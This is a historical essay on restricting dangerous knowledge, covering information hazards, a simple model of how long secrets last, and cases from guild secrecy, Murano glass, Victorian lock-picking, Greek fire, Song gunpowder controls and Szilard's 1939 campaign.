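# Restricting Access to Dangerous Knowledge: The Record of Guilds, State Secrecy and Licensing

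## What it means to restrict dangerous knowledge, and how to tell whether it worked

Restricting dangerous knowledge means trying to prevent harm by controlling who may learn, hold or pass on certain information and skills. Craft guilds swore their members to secrecy, royal courts kept useful recipes secret, and in the twentieth century states built large legal systems of classified documents, licences and export permits. The restricted knowledge has ranged from workshop methods to the physics of nuclear weapons, the genetics of viruses and the mathematics of codes. Both sides of the long dispute over such measures can accept that true information sometimes does harm, but they disagree about whether an authority reduces that harm by restricting the information.

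Hierarchical restriction means any arrangement in which an authority, such as a guild, king, ministry or court, decides who may hold, use or pass on some knowledge and punishes those who disobey. Misuse means using knowledge to cause serious harm, whether by an outsider, an insider whom the authority approved, or the authority itself. The definition includes the authority because otherwise a state that kept a weapon secret and then used it against civilians would count as a success.

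Hierarchical restriction takes five main forms:

- Membership: a body admits people by apprenticeship, oath or family and teaches only its own members. A guild is the standard case.
- Classification: the law marks certain information as secret and confines it to cleared people who need it for their work.
- Licensing: a person may hold a material, run a facility or carry out an activity only with permission, which comes with conditions and inspections.
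- Export control: goods, software or technical information may go to foreigners only if the state agrees.
- Prior restraint: a government order stops publication before it happens. The US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites as a precedent, lets the government forbid publication of patent applications that bear on national security.

Licensing often controls a machine or material needed to use dangerous knowledge, rather than the knowledge itself. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares the governance of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and identifies the contrast between physical and nonphysical assets as one of three themes in those histories.

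Secrecy also exists without any such authority. In *Loose Talk*, a review of Alex Wellerstein's history of American nuclear secrecy, Shapin (2021) contrasts firms, which guard formulas for profit, with states, which officially keep secrets for the welfare of the nation. Guilds fit this division badly because they punished members who talked, but often did so to protect an income. Scientists ordinarily publish openly, but how much they share varies. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (Hagendorff, 2019) lists steps that run from a bare idea through a concept paper and training data to source code and a finished product. The less a researcher shares, the more skill an outsider needs to reproduce the work.

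The closest alternative to hierarchical restriction is voluntary restraint among peers, where scientists choose not to publish and nobody can punish one who does. Its weakness is partly statistical, as Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose that N well-meaning scientists can each release the same result, that releasing it would do net harm, and that each estimates the value of release with independent random error. Whether the result is released then depends on the most optimistic estimate. If each scientist has probability p of wrongly thinking release beneficial, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If the true harm equals one standard deviation of the error, p is about 16%, and with four scientists the chance of a release is about half.

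This is a fair argument for having somebody in charge, but Bostrom and colleagues note that vetoes have the same structure. When any one of several people can block an initiative, too many good ones fail. A hierarchy that lets any one of several censors stop a paper will therefore block too many good papers instead of releasing too many dangerous ones.

### The case for restriction

Much of the modern vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined an information hazard in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The information may be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or just an idea. A well-prepared developer who knows that a fission bomb is possible can work out the details. Drawing attention to information can also be hazardous. An adversary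 has a vast number of possible ways of doing harm to search through, so a publication that picks out the most potent ones can help him even if every fact in it was already public.

Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody knows how to put a ball back. Bostrom illustrates this with an imagined history of "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce. If it had required only glass, metal and a battery, a few malicious people could have destroyed city after city.

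Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, preventive policing and global governance are weak, and people have a wide range of motives, with a few willing to destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In a skeptical reply, also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson said he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage, and worried that extreme cases make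 bad law.

Even if the hypothesis is true, it does not quite support secrecy. In the imagined history, Szilard tries secrecy and fails. If he tells colleagues why they should stop publishing, he spreads the idea, and if he doesn't, they carry on. If the government bans nuclear physics, students barred from the field try to guess the reason, and some guess right. Scientists abroad discover the idea independently. Bostrom therefore calls censorship "at best a stopgap measure" and looks to surveillance and global governance for anything more general.

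Restriction can still be useful even if it only works for a while. Some dangerous technologies will at first require rare skill and special equipment, and during those few years screening laboratory staff might keep them from the wrong person while others build defences. The fair case for restriction, and the one we can test against history, is that it gives people time to prepare while few can use the knowledge.

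### The argument in six premises

Stated explicitly, the argument that restriction from above prevents misuse goes like this:

1. Identification: the authority can tell in advance which knowledge is dangerous.
2. Containment: the insiders keep the secret.
3. No second source: outsiders cannot get the knowledge in time without a leak, for example by discovering it themselves or buying it from a foreign supplier.
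4. Necessity: without the knowledge, outsiders cannot do the harm.
5. Trustworthy insiders: those who hold the knowledge, the authority included, do not misuse it.
6. Acceptable cost: the harm prevented exceeds the cost of the restriction.

Therefore, restriction prevents misuse at a price worth paying.

The argument appears to be valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion in a particular case has to say which premise is false there. The premises can also hold in part. For example, an authority that wants a ten-year delay needs containment to last, and no second source to appear, only for those ten years.

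Dangerous knowledge is hard to identify because harmless pieces of information can become significant when someone combines them. American lawyers call this the "mosaic" theory, which appears in *Limiting Knowledge in a Democracy* (2010), an issue of the journal *Social Research* on official secrecy. An authority that takes the theory seriously has no obvious point at which to stop restricting information. Defensive knowledge is also hard to classify, because the design of a detection system may also teach an attacker how to avoid detection.

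The second and third premises are distinct, because a secret can end without anyone betraying it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) use the term "counterfactual possession" for cases where attackers would have obtained the knowledge even if it had not been published, whether by discovering it themselves or getting it from one another. Researchers often add that another group would soon have published anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe don't accept this as an excuse, and ask what decision a researcher would want the whole field to adopt. An authority can impose such a decision, but only on people within its power.

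The fourth premise concerns what outsiders can do with the knowledge once they have it. Those who gain most from a publication are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", able to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. Restriction can make a difference only to this group, because anyone less capable could not use the secret and anyone more capable does not need it. Some of what the group needs may be tacit knowledge, which is skill that people gain by practice and cannot get from a document. They may also face a chokepoint, a scarce material, machine or skill without which the knowledge is useless. An authority that controls the chokepoint can prevent harm even after the secret is out, but in that case licensing prevented the harm, not secrecy. If the ingredients are already everywhere, as in Bostrom's story of glass and batteries, controlling materials fails too.

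The fifth premise is easy to forget because insiders usually design the restrictions. The sixth must cover everything that openness would have provided, including any defences people might have built with the knowledge.

### Why success is hard to measure

Misuse that a restriction prevented leaves no trace. In 2019 nine states had nuclear weapons and, as Bostrom notes, no non-state group was thought to have one. This doesn't show whether secrecy contributed a great deal or very little, because the material for a weapon is very hard to make, treaties and other efforts against proliferation played a part, and nobody knows how many groups ever seriously tried to get one.

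The surviving evidence also overrepresents failures, because secrets enter the historical record most readily when they get out. Hagendorff concedes that research on forbidden knowledge is difficult because little can be known about what is not public. A craft method that died with its last master may leave nothing behind. By contrast, Shapin observes that state secrecy obliges officials to preserve papers they might otherwise have lost or shredded, and some of these eventually reach public archives. Historians can therefore study successful secrecy better in a modern ministry than in a medieval workshop.

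Many secrets were kept for profit. A workshop that kept its recipe secret for two centuries shows that people can contain knowledge, but it shows nothing about whether doing so prevents harm unless the recipe was dangerous. Bostrom, who takes information hazards very seriously, warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests.

Secrecy can also make it harder to find out how much secrecy is needed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers who test whether AI systems help people make biological or chemical weapons risk breaking security laws or treaties, so they often use harmless substitute tasks. Governments also classify much of the relevant data. These limits leave substantial uncertainty about the size of the risk that would justify the restrictions.

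A restriction should therefore be judged by how much delay it gained or harm it avoided compared with a world without it. Such comparisons can be made, though only roughly. Spies in the American bomb project helped the Soviet Union reach its first atomic test in 1949. Bostrom, relying on the historian David Holloway, reports that the Soviet effort would have succeeded within another year or two without them. This is an estimate of how much time the leaks saved the Soviets. To estimate how much delay secrecy gained, one would have to imagine the Americans publishing everything.

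Delay is also not always a benefit, because it can leave people exposed to a problem that someone could have fixed had they known of it. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a software maker can often repair a newly disclosed flaw within weeks and send the repair to every user, so disclosure, after some warning to the maker, tends to help the defenders. This reasoning does not apply to a virus for which nobody can make a vaccine, or to the weakness in master-key locks that a researcher published in 2003, for which the only complete remedy was to give up master keys. In such cases, secrecy may protect people.

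### A model of how long a secret lasts

Delay at least lends itself to simple arithmetic. Suppose that n insiders hold a secret, that each leaks it at a yearly rate h, and that outsiders rediscover it at a yearly rate r. If these events are independent and the rates stay constant, the rates add up. The chance that the secret survives for t years is e^(−(nh + r)t), and its expected life is

1/(nh + r).

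If a secret has 1,000 insiders, a leak rate of 0.0001 (one leak per ten thousand person-years) and a rediscovery rate of 0.2 (outsiders need five years on average), its expected life is 1/(0.1 + 0.2), or 3.3 years. These figures are illustrative, but the rediscovery rate is not absurd. Shapin reports that after Hiroshima, scientists thought other countries might have the bomb in as little as five years.

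| Case | Expected life of the secret |
|---|---|
| 1,000 insiders, h = 0.0001, r = 0.2 | 3.3 years |
| Half as many insiders | 4.0 years |
| No leaks at all | 5.0 years |
| 1,000 insiders, half the rate of rediscovery | 5.0 years |

Dismissing half the staff keeps the secret eight months longer. Perfect loyalty from everyone adds 20 months, as does halving the rate at which outsiders rediscover the secret, even if the leaks continue. When outsiders are more likely to rediscover the secret than staff are to leak it, the third premise limits what containment can achieve.

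The model leaves out a great deal. It treats all insiders alike, although organisations divide knowledge among their staff. According to Shapin, Wellerstein guesses that perhaps 1% of the bomb project's employees knew before Hiroshima that its goal was a weapon, so the right n may be far smaller than the number of employees. The model also treats a secret as either fully kept or fully lost, when leaks are often partial and may reach one rival instead of the public. It assumes that secrecy does not change r, whereas Bostrom suggests that an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may infer that the idea is valuable and look harder. A secret can also end without anyone misusing the knowledge. The formula addresses the premises about containment and second sources, but not the other four.

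The value of h is not constant either. Swire (2015), in *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets*, argued that secrets that once would have lasted 25 or 50 years now come out sooner. In Just Security, Swire attributed this partly to easy online publication and the replacement of lifetime staff by contractors. Swire also compared views of Edward Snowden, the contractor who exposed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013. Nobody Swire asked in the intelligence services called Snowden a whistleblower, but an executive at a large Silicon Valley company thought more than 90% of its employees would. Agencies that recruit from both groups are therefore unlikely to have a single leak rate.

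There is a published estimate of h, though its author had another purpose. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show that large conspiracies soon collapse, and worked backwards from three that did:

- the NSA's surveillance programme PRISM, with 30,000 staff and six years to exposure;
- the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from men with syphilis, with 6,700 staff and 25 years;
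- unsound forensic testing at the FBI, with 500 staff and six years.

Assuming that exposure had become at least an even chance by the time it happened, the yearly rates per person are 0.0000041, 0.0000042 and 0.000245. The illustrative rate of 0.0001 lies within that range. Grimes's formula for the combined rate, 1 − (1 − h)^n, differs slightly from nh, giving 0.095 instead of 0.1 for 1,000 people. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) later fixed the equations for groups that change in size, but the constant-size case used here still holds.

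At most, this method shows that 0.0001 is not a wild guess. Grimes counted whole workforces, most of whom probably knew nothing, which pushes the estimated rates down. All three secrets came out, which Grimes admits may push the rates up. The insiders were also hiding wrongdoing, so some had a moral reason to talk that someone guarding a weapon design may lack. Such data would also miss a spy who quietly informs a foreign government.

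The rate of rediscovery has been measured in one field, software security. Black Hat's *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, a conference presentation of RAND Corporation research, reports that other people independently found 5.7% of a set of secret software flaws per year, and that this figure depends heavily on the interval examined. If r is 0.057 and the other numbers are unchanged, the expected life rises to 6.4 years, and halving the number of insiders adds almost three years instead of eight months.

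The uncertainty about h also matters less when r is high. With 1,000 insiders and r at 0.2, Grimes's lowest and highest rates give expected lives of 4.9 and 2.2 years, a modest gap even though the rates differ sixtyfold. If outsiders have no chance of rediscovering the secret, the same two rates give about 240 years and about four.

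## Secrets kept by guilds and courts before modern science

The leak rates in the previous section come from modern organisations, whose staff can resign and find other work. Guilds and courts before about 1800 had more control over the people who knew their secrets, and their records cover centuries. Most guild secrets were commercial, however, so they are better evidence of whether knowledge can be contained than of whether misuse can be prevented. The evidence on misuse comes from locks and two weapons, Greek fire and gunpowder.

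### How a guild controlled knowledge

A craft guild was an association of masters who held the exclusive legal right to practise a trade in a town. Little of their knowledge was written down, so the guild guarded it by controlling people. A boy usually joined a master's household between the ages of 13 and 15. He owed the master obedience and could not marry during his apprenticeship, which normally lasted seven years in England under a statute of 1563 and five to ten years for a Paris locksmith. Epstein (2006), in *Transferring Technical Knowledge and Innovating in Europe, c.1200-c.1800*, compared these terms with the roughly ten years people need to reach the top level in chess or music. Guild statutes never specified what an apprentice should learn, because the training, as Epstein put it, was "in the master craftsman's head and hands".

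From the late thirteenth century, candidates for mastership in the most skilled crafts increasingly had to pass an examination or make a masterpiece. A Paris locksmith's masterpiece was a lock and its key. Les livres d'architecture's notice on *La fidelle ouverture de lart de serrurier*, a locksmith's manual of 1627, reports that some candidates spent two years or more on the piece and that the expense could ruin them. New masters also swore an oath to keep the guild's rules. After investing so much in his trade, a new master had good reason to keep its secrets.

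Guilds also kept their numbers down. Seventeenth-century Paris had half a million inhabitants, but according to Ogilvie's *The Economics of Guilds*, its metal-engravers' guild allowed at most 20 masters and its clockmakers' guild 72. A century earlier the city's grocers charged a journeyman, a trained worker who was not yet a master, about nine years' wages to become one. Very few guilds admitted women except as masters' widows, and most shut out Jews, migrants and anyone who could not pay. Leaving could be expensive too. In 1781 a pinmakers' guild in Normandy, with the town authorities' backing, fined a journeyman five years' wages for quitting his job against the rules.

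Such rules reduced the number of insiders and their reasons to leak. But apprentices were insiders too. Epstein cites estimates that between 30% and 50% of apprentices in sixteenth- and seventeenth-century London, Bristol and Norwich left before finishing their terms. Many took what they had learned to villages and small towns, where employers required less skill.

Guilds seem to have been better at licensing the use of skills than at keeping outsiders ignorant of them. Many of the punishments Ogilvie describes had nothing to do with secrets. In 1669 a town court fined a weaver named Hannss Schrotter the equivalent of a maidservant's yearly wage for employing a female servant to weave. She evidently knew how to weave, and the court was punishing the use of that skill, which makes this a form of licensing.

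### Murano

The glassmakers of Venice are the usual example of a guild that kept its secrets by force. Francesca Trivellato examines their records in *Guilds, Innovation, and the European Economy, 1400-1800*, a collection edited by Epstein and Prak (2008). The glassblowers had guild statutes by 1271. In 1291 the government ordered all glass kilns to move to Murano, an island about 1.5 km north of the city, to keep fire away from Venice. People often describe the move as a way to isolate men who knew too much. It did put the whole trade in one place where the authorities could watch it.

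Venice came to treat the "secrets" of Murano as a matter of state. The guild obstructed skilled men who wanted to emigrate, and the state severely punished anyone who took skills or raw materials abroad. Trivellato adds that people often broke these rules anyway.

Glassmaking secrets were not well kept within Murano either. All the furnaces stood along one street, and news of a technique spread fast. In the first half of the fifteenth century, Murano glassmakers developed a crystal glass more transparent than any before it, and within a few decades most producers there knew how to make it. Families valued their recipe books enough to include them in dowries, and rivals sometimes stole the books. The guild's statutes contained almost no technical information. The 1271 statutes limited the number of openings in a kiln, specified the firewood and banned ash made from ferns, and later versions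 dropped some of these rules.

Venice nevertheless led Europe in glass from the fifteenth century to the late seventeenth. Trivellato attributes this to highly skilled labour and purified raw materials, so the lead alone does not show that containment worked. The best ash came from Syria and Egypt, and the silica from pebbles in the Ticino and Adige rivers. Craftsmen who slipped away took their skill with them but lost access to these suppliers. In 1612 the Florentine priest Antonio Neri published the first printed manual of glassmaking. In 1676 an English patent covered a lead crystal, and a Bohemian glassmaker produced a potash crystal. Trivellato thinks both owed a good deal to emigrant Venetians and to Neri's book, though neither copied Venetian crystal and both used cheaper materials.

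France challenged Venice most directly in mirror-making. In 1665 and 1666 Jean-Baptiste Colbert, the chief economic minister of Louis XIV, attracted a group of Murano glassworkers to Paris and set up a royal company to make mirrors on a larger scale than Venice did. Venetian envoys threatened the men and offered them pardons to get them back. Several went home in 1667, but the company continued without them.

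In Trivellato's account, the real turning point came in 1688, when the French patented a technique that Murano had never had, and that therefore could not have been stolen from there. They cast mirror glass by pouring it onto a large surface and then polished it, while the Venetians blew theirs into cylinders and stretched it by hand. Casting gave much larger plates in half the time, and unskilled workers could do most of the work.

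Venice responded by protecting its producers. The master glassblowers secured a ban on all imports of foreign mirrors, including the large French ones that no Venetian workshop could supply. The number of master mirror makers in Venice had risen from 356 in 1595 to 809 in 1672. French competition then began to hurt their trade, and in the 1670s their guild stopped taking apprentices for ten years. Murano did not adopt casting until the mid-nineteenth century. Trivellato attributes this partly to the masters' self-interest and partly to good sense, since casting needed far more capital and the French already held the market. The glassmakers turned to beads and small mirrors, and by the later eighteenth century they were producing about twice as much as two hundred years earlier. Venice lost its lead in large mirrors and fine crystal because the secret got out, but its glass industry survived.

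The text most often quoted as evidence that Venice sent assassins after runaway glassmakers is a supposed statute of the state inquisitors. It orders that a runaway craftsman's relatives be imprisoned and, if he still refuses to return, that he be killed. The French historian Pierre Daru printed it in 1819, but later historians of Venice rejected the collection it came from as a forgery. When some of the Murano glassmakers in Paris died in 1667, people suspected poison but never proved it. The French industry survived, whether or not Venice had any of them killed.

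Murano's glassmaking secrets leaked for centuries without great harm to Venice. The damage came when a French workshop invented something better. Harsher treatment of emigrants might have delayed Colbert by a few years, but it could not have prevented that invention.

### Whether guilds spread skill or protected incomes

Historians disagree about what guilds were for, which affects how much secrecy we should read into them. Epstein argues that guilds solved a training problem. A master who spent years teaching a boy lost his investment if a competitor hired the boy away, so masters would otherwise teach too little. Guilds punished members who poached apprentices, and they protected apprentices against masters who taught them badly.

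Artisans then carried their skills with them around Europe. According to Epstein, technological leadership passed from northern Italy to southern Germany and Bohemia, then to the southern Low Countries, the Dutch Republic and finally Britain, with each new leader building on the knowledge of the last. This was possible only because technicians were free enough to move and rival rulers competed to hire them. On this account, such leaks were one of the main ways technical knowledge spread through Europe.

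Ogilvie grants that guilds sometimes did useful things but holds that they mainly protected and enriched their members. A guild obtained a legal monopoly from a ruler, charged more than a free market would have allowed, and gave the ruler part of the gain in return for enforcing the monopoly. That would explain how guilds could last so long even if they did no good for anyone but their members and rulers. It also fits the geography, since guilds weakened after 1500 in England and the Low Countries, which had the most dynamic economies in Europe, and stayed strong in much of the rest of the continent. To please their guilds, most European governments also kept out cheap ribbons made on a new multi-shuttle frame.

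Neither side can easily show what would have happened without guilds. Epstein points out that a guild's power usually ended at the town wall, so a better way of training people could have developed outside it, but for highly skilled work none did before the nineteenth century. He also cites building workers' pay. Around 1300 a skilled man earned about 2.2 times as much as a labourer, but by about 1500 he earned only 1.5 to 1.7 times as much, which suggests that skill became more plentiful as guilds multiplied. However, the Black Death struck in the middle of that period, and a shortage of labourers would also have narrowed the gap. Ogilvie's comparison has a similar weakness, because England and the Low Countries differed from their neighbours in many ways besides their guilds.

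Trivellato's evidence from Venice does not fully support either side. The Murano guild never opposed cheaper raw materials and welcomed horse-driven mills for grinding pebbles, yet it kept French mirrors out. Trivellato agrees with Ogilvie that guilds exploited women and other outsiders, but denies that this made them hostile to new techniques in general.

Whether Epstein or Ogilvie is right, a famous guild monopoly is weak evidence that outsiders lacked the knowledge. On Epstein's account, guilds spread knowledge as a by-product of training people who later left. If Ogilvie is right, guilds were defending an income, and they could defend it in court even against competitors who knew the trade well. Outsiders often did lack the skill that comes from years in a workshop, but guilds didn't need to hide that skill.

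### Locks and the argument that burglars already know

Locksmiths are an exception among the crafts, because anyone who understands a lock may be able to open someone else's. The *Livre des métiers*, a collection of Paris trade statutes drawn up by the provost Étienne Boileau in about 1260, included rules for them. Bourlet (2015), in *Le Livre des métiers dit d'Étienne Boileau*, describes such rules as part of the slow establishment of written labour law in the city. A provision often attributed to the locksmiths' statutes, though the attribution deserves some caution, forbade a master to make a key unless he had the lock in front of him in his workshop. The idea is sensible, because it would stop a thief from ordering a key from a wax impression. Like most licensing, it sets a condition on an activity, and it hides nothing about how keys work.

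Locksmiths also kept their methods secret. Les livres d'architecture reports that masters passed them on by word of mouth. Mathurin Jousse, a master locksmith who wrote a manual of the trade in 1627, complained that its most knowledgeable men had died without sharing their discoveries. The king licensed the disclosure by granting Jousse a privilege to sell the book, but the book may not have disclosed much. When Duhamel du Monceau wrote the French Academy of Sciences' treatise on the subject in 1767, he found that Jousse's book described only a few showpieces and was of little use.

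The fear of teaching burglars to pick locks became a public issue in London in 1851. Alfred Charles Hobbs, who represented the American lockmakers Day & Newell at the Great Exhibition, announced that every lock made in Britain up to then could be picked easily. On 22 July, in front of eleven witnesses, he opened the lock on a strong-room door in Westminster. The lock was made by Chubb, one of the two best-known British makers. Opening it took him 25 minutes, and locking it again took another seven. He had invited Chubb to watch, but nobody from the firm came.

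The other leading maker, Bramah, had for decades displayed a padlock in its Piccadilly window and offered 200 guineas to anyone who could make an instrument to open it. Three arbitrators sealed the lock between boards and gave Hobbs thirty days. He opened it after 51 hours of work over 16 days. Bramah paid but protested that nobody had watched Hobbs work, and said later that the lock was forty years old and had iron parts where the firm now used steel. The Exhibition's jury also doubted that a lock was insecure merely because someone had picked it under conditions no burglar would have.

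*The Times* worried that a taste for lock-picking would spread among people in whom it was "not at all to be desired", and some journalists refused to print the method. Hobbs and Dodd replied in a small 1853 book, *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks*, edited by the science writer Charles Tomlinson. They called the worry a fallacy because rogues "know already much more than we can teach them". Honest people need to know when a lock is weak, they argued, since the dishonest will probably be the first to act on the knowledge, and open discussion would lead inventors to make better locks. They compared this with newspaper reports on adulterated milk, from which only the customers learned anything, because milkmen already knew all the tricks. Hobbs was hardly neutral, as he had new locks of his own to promote and checked every sheet of the book before it went to press.

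The treatise offers little evidence on whether burglars really knew more, but it does show that the secret was already public. A contributor to the *Encyclopædia Britannica* had explained the principle of Hobbs's method some twenty years earlier. Before that, someone had advertised in the newspapers that he would open Bramah locks for owners who had lost their keys, and Bramah had changed its design in response. Yet the British lock trade seems to have paid little attention to the method until Hobbs arrived.

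But there is little evidence that burglars used it. Churchill (2015), in *The spectacle of security*, searched Chubb's archive on the controversy and found several contemporary attempts to check. In 1853 a Wolverhampton newspaper reported no known robbery in which anyone had picked a Chubb lock, despite two years of publicity. The safe-maker George Price made "numerous enquiries" and found no thief who had picked a good modern lock. A decade later Price examined 36 recent safe-breakings and found that only two involved picking.

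Thieves had easier ways to get in than picking locks. The men who stole gold from the South-Eastern Railway in 1855 used copies of the original keys to open safes fitted with Chubb locks. In 1865 a gang broke into a jeweller's shop in Cornhill, in the City of London, left the safe's lock alone and hammered metal wedges into the frame until they could wrench the door open. Owners were often most at risk from people they had let in. Chubb had told the Society of Arts in January 1851 that professional burglars watched a house to learn its routines and bribed the servants to let them take impressions for false keys.

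This evidence has gaps. A picked lock shows no damage, so an owner who found his safe empty might blame a servant with a key. The Wolverhampton paper was Chubb's local paper, and Price sold safes in competition with others. Still, two cases in 36 is a small share, so the treatise's claim looks wrong as stated. Burglars apparently knew less than Hobbs about picking locks, but they did not need that skill.

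The conclusion that publication did little harm still holds, but for different reasons. Of the six premises, necessity was false because thieves could do the damage without the knowledge. Few people could have used it, either. *Fraser's Magazine* remarked in 1852 that Hobbs had taught every lock-picker in England the method, "if he possesses the requisite tools and fingers". The group that Shevlane and Dafoe place in the Goldilocks zone, able to apply a discovery but not to make it, must have been very small, and even fewer people could spend 51 hours alone with a lock.

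The prediction that openness would improve locks was more accurate, though not completely. Chubb added notches to its mechanism to defeat the method Hobbs had shown, and Bramah corrected the faults in its old padlock. Applications for lock patents rose sharply in the 1850s, partly because of a new patent law in 1852. Chubb's sales revenue roughly doubled between 1850–51 and 1860–61, in a growing economy, partly because the contests persuaded owners that their old locks were out of date. Cheaper, much weaker locks remained common throughout the century, so many householders gained nothing. Churchill also argues that the contests made the industry so preoccupied with picking that it neglected the safes themselves. Burglars were using other methods, and the Cornhill gang exploited this neglect.

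A trial from the same year shows the difference between keeping a lock's design secret and keeping its key secret, which people tend to confuse. William Garbutt, a working locksmith once employed at Bramah, accepted a challenge to pick the American firm's own bank lock. The arbitrators let him see it taken apart, and Hobbs lent him a smaller lock of the same design to study. They hid only the arrangement of the ten movable pieces on the key. Garbutt gave up after thirty days without opening the lock.

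Since the pieces can go in any order, n of them allow n! arrangements. At one trial a minute, trying all 720 arrangements of six pieces takes 12 hours. Ten pieces would take about seven years, and fifteen about two and a half million years. Another locksmith, Jeremiah Smith, found the right order on a six-piece lock in just under seven hours, using a copy of the true key whose pieces he could rearrange. The design could be completely public as long as the owner kept his arrangement secret and could change it if somebody saw it. Guilds had no such protection, because a master could not simply replace a recipe that had leaked.

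### Greek fire

Weapons raise an obvious worry about misuse, which here mostly means use by the enemy. Greek fire was a burning liquid that Byzantine ships shot at other vessels from the 670s, when it helped save Constantinople from an Arab fleet. According to the chronicler Theophanes, the Byzantines themselves got it from a migrant craftsman, a builder named Kallinikos who had fled Syria.

The Byzantines guarded Greek fire closely. In the tenth century the emperor Constantine VII told his son to refuse any foreigner who asked for it, and to say that an angel had revealed it to Constantine the Great on condition that only Christians in the capital make it. He added that a general who took a bribe to hand it over was killed by fire from heaven at a church door. This advice is the best surviving statement of Byzantine policy on the weapon, but it is plainly also propaganda.

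The historian Alex Roland's *Secrecy, Technology, and War* (1992) gives the fullest account of how the Byzantines kept Greek fire secret. In his reading, Greek fire was a system that needed the liquid, the apparatus that projected it, a suitable ship and a trained crew. The Byzantines divided knowledge of these parts among different people, so a captured sailor could describe his own task but not how to make the whole system. Theophanes reports that the Bulgars took 36 of the projecting tubes and some of the liquid when they captured the town of Mesembria in 812, but no source records that they ever used them.

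Dividing a secret among several groups makes it harder to leak. In the model, a single talkative insider ends the secret. If a rival instead needs a leak from each of three groups, and each group leaks independently with a 10% chance in some period, the chance that all three leak is 0.1%. However, the system also fails if any one group dies out. When the Fourth Crusade attacked Constantinople in 1203 and 1204, the defenders sent ordinary burning ships against the enemy, and no account mentions Greek fire. Roland suggested that the Byzantines had protected the art so well that they lost it themselves. Other causes are possible, since the navy had decayed and the empire no longer controlled some of the regions that might have supplied the materials.

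This case calls for caution. Roland inferred the division of knowledge from indirect evidence; no Byzantine official wrote down the scheme. The Bulgars had no real war fleet in 812, so they may have had little use for a naval weapon even if they understood it. Arab armies also had their own incendiaries, which made the Byzantine secret less valuable even if no one stole it.

Pamela Long and Alex Roland argued in *Military Secrecy in Antiquity and Early Medieval Europe* (1994) that modern writers, used to state secrecy about weapons, had assumed that ancient states were secretive too. Greek and Roman engineers wrote openly about catapults and siege machines, and when the surviving texts don't mention a weapon, lost texts or lack of interest may explain the omission as well as secrecy does. Greek fire shows that a court could keep a military secret for several centuries, but given this evidence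 it looks like an exception.

Keeping Greek fire secret also did not restrain the court itself. Emperors used it against rebel fleets as well as foreign ones, and whether that was misuse depends on one's view of the rebels.

### Gunpowder under the Song

The Song dynasty, which ruled China from 960 and lost the north in 1127, tried to restrict the materials used to make gunpowder. It had published recipes in an official military manual of 1044, and state workshops made the weapons. *The Gunpowder Epic* (Needham et al., 1986) describes edicts of the 1060s and 1070s that first forbade people in the northern border provinces to sell sulphur and saltpetre to foreigners, then banned all private trade in them. In modern terms, this was an export control on essential ingredients, backed by a state monopoly. The court was targeting the Liao empire and the Tangut state of Western Xia.

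The edicts may have worked for a while, since there is little sign that either neighbour made much use of gunpowder in the following decades. But the gunpowder weapons of that time were mostly incendiaries with modest effect, and a cavalry power might not have wanted them much. We cannot tell how much of any delay the edicts caused.

The Jurchen, a people from the north-east who founded the Jin dynasty, got round the ban by conquest. They destroyed the Liao, invaded the Song and took its capital, Kaifeng, early in 1127. According to Tonio Andrade's *The Gunpowder Age* (2016), the defenders used gunpowder weapons against the Jin, who quickly adopted them. Victory brought the Jin craftsmen, stores and the northern provinces whose trade the edicts had tried to block. By 1221 Jin troops besieging a Song city were throwing iron-cased bombs, which were more dangerous than any weapon in the manual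 of 1044.

The Mongols acquired gunpowder from the Jin in much the same way. Jin defenders used iron bombs against them at Kaifeng in 1232. The Jin dynasty fell two years later, and its engineers went to work for the Mongols. Defectors brought the Mongols other skills. The Song general Liu Zheng changed sides in 1261 and helped them build the river fleet they needed to conquer the south, which they finished doing in 1279. The Mongol fleet that attacked Japan in 1281 carried ceramic bombs, some of which divers have recovered from the seabed.

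An export ban can make a material scarce for a neighbour who has to buy it, but not for one who can seize the mines and workshops. The Song had made Kaifeng more valuable to capture by gathering so many of their weapon-makers there. The Jin faced the same problem with the Mongols in Kaifeng a little over a century later.

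## Scientists who withheld their results, from fission to bird flu

Byzantine emperors and Song ministers restricted what other people knew, but in the twentieth century several groups of scientists tried to restrict their own discoveries, usually without any law requiring it. Their efforts are a useful comparison for restriction by authorities, especially for testing the premise that dangerous knowledge can be identified. A researcher who has just made a discovery normally understands it better than any official, so if researchers misjudge which results are dangerous, a censor is unlikely to do much better.

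### Szilard's campaign of 1939

In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart reconstructed the first such attempt from private papers and interviews. From 1933 Leo Szilard believed that a nuclear chain reaction might release enormous energy. He persuaded the British government to keep his patent on the idea secret, and in 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought the chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms Szilard was then considering.

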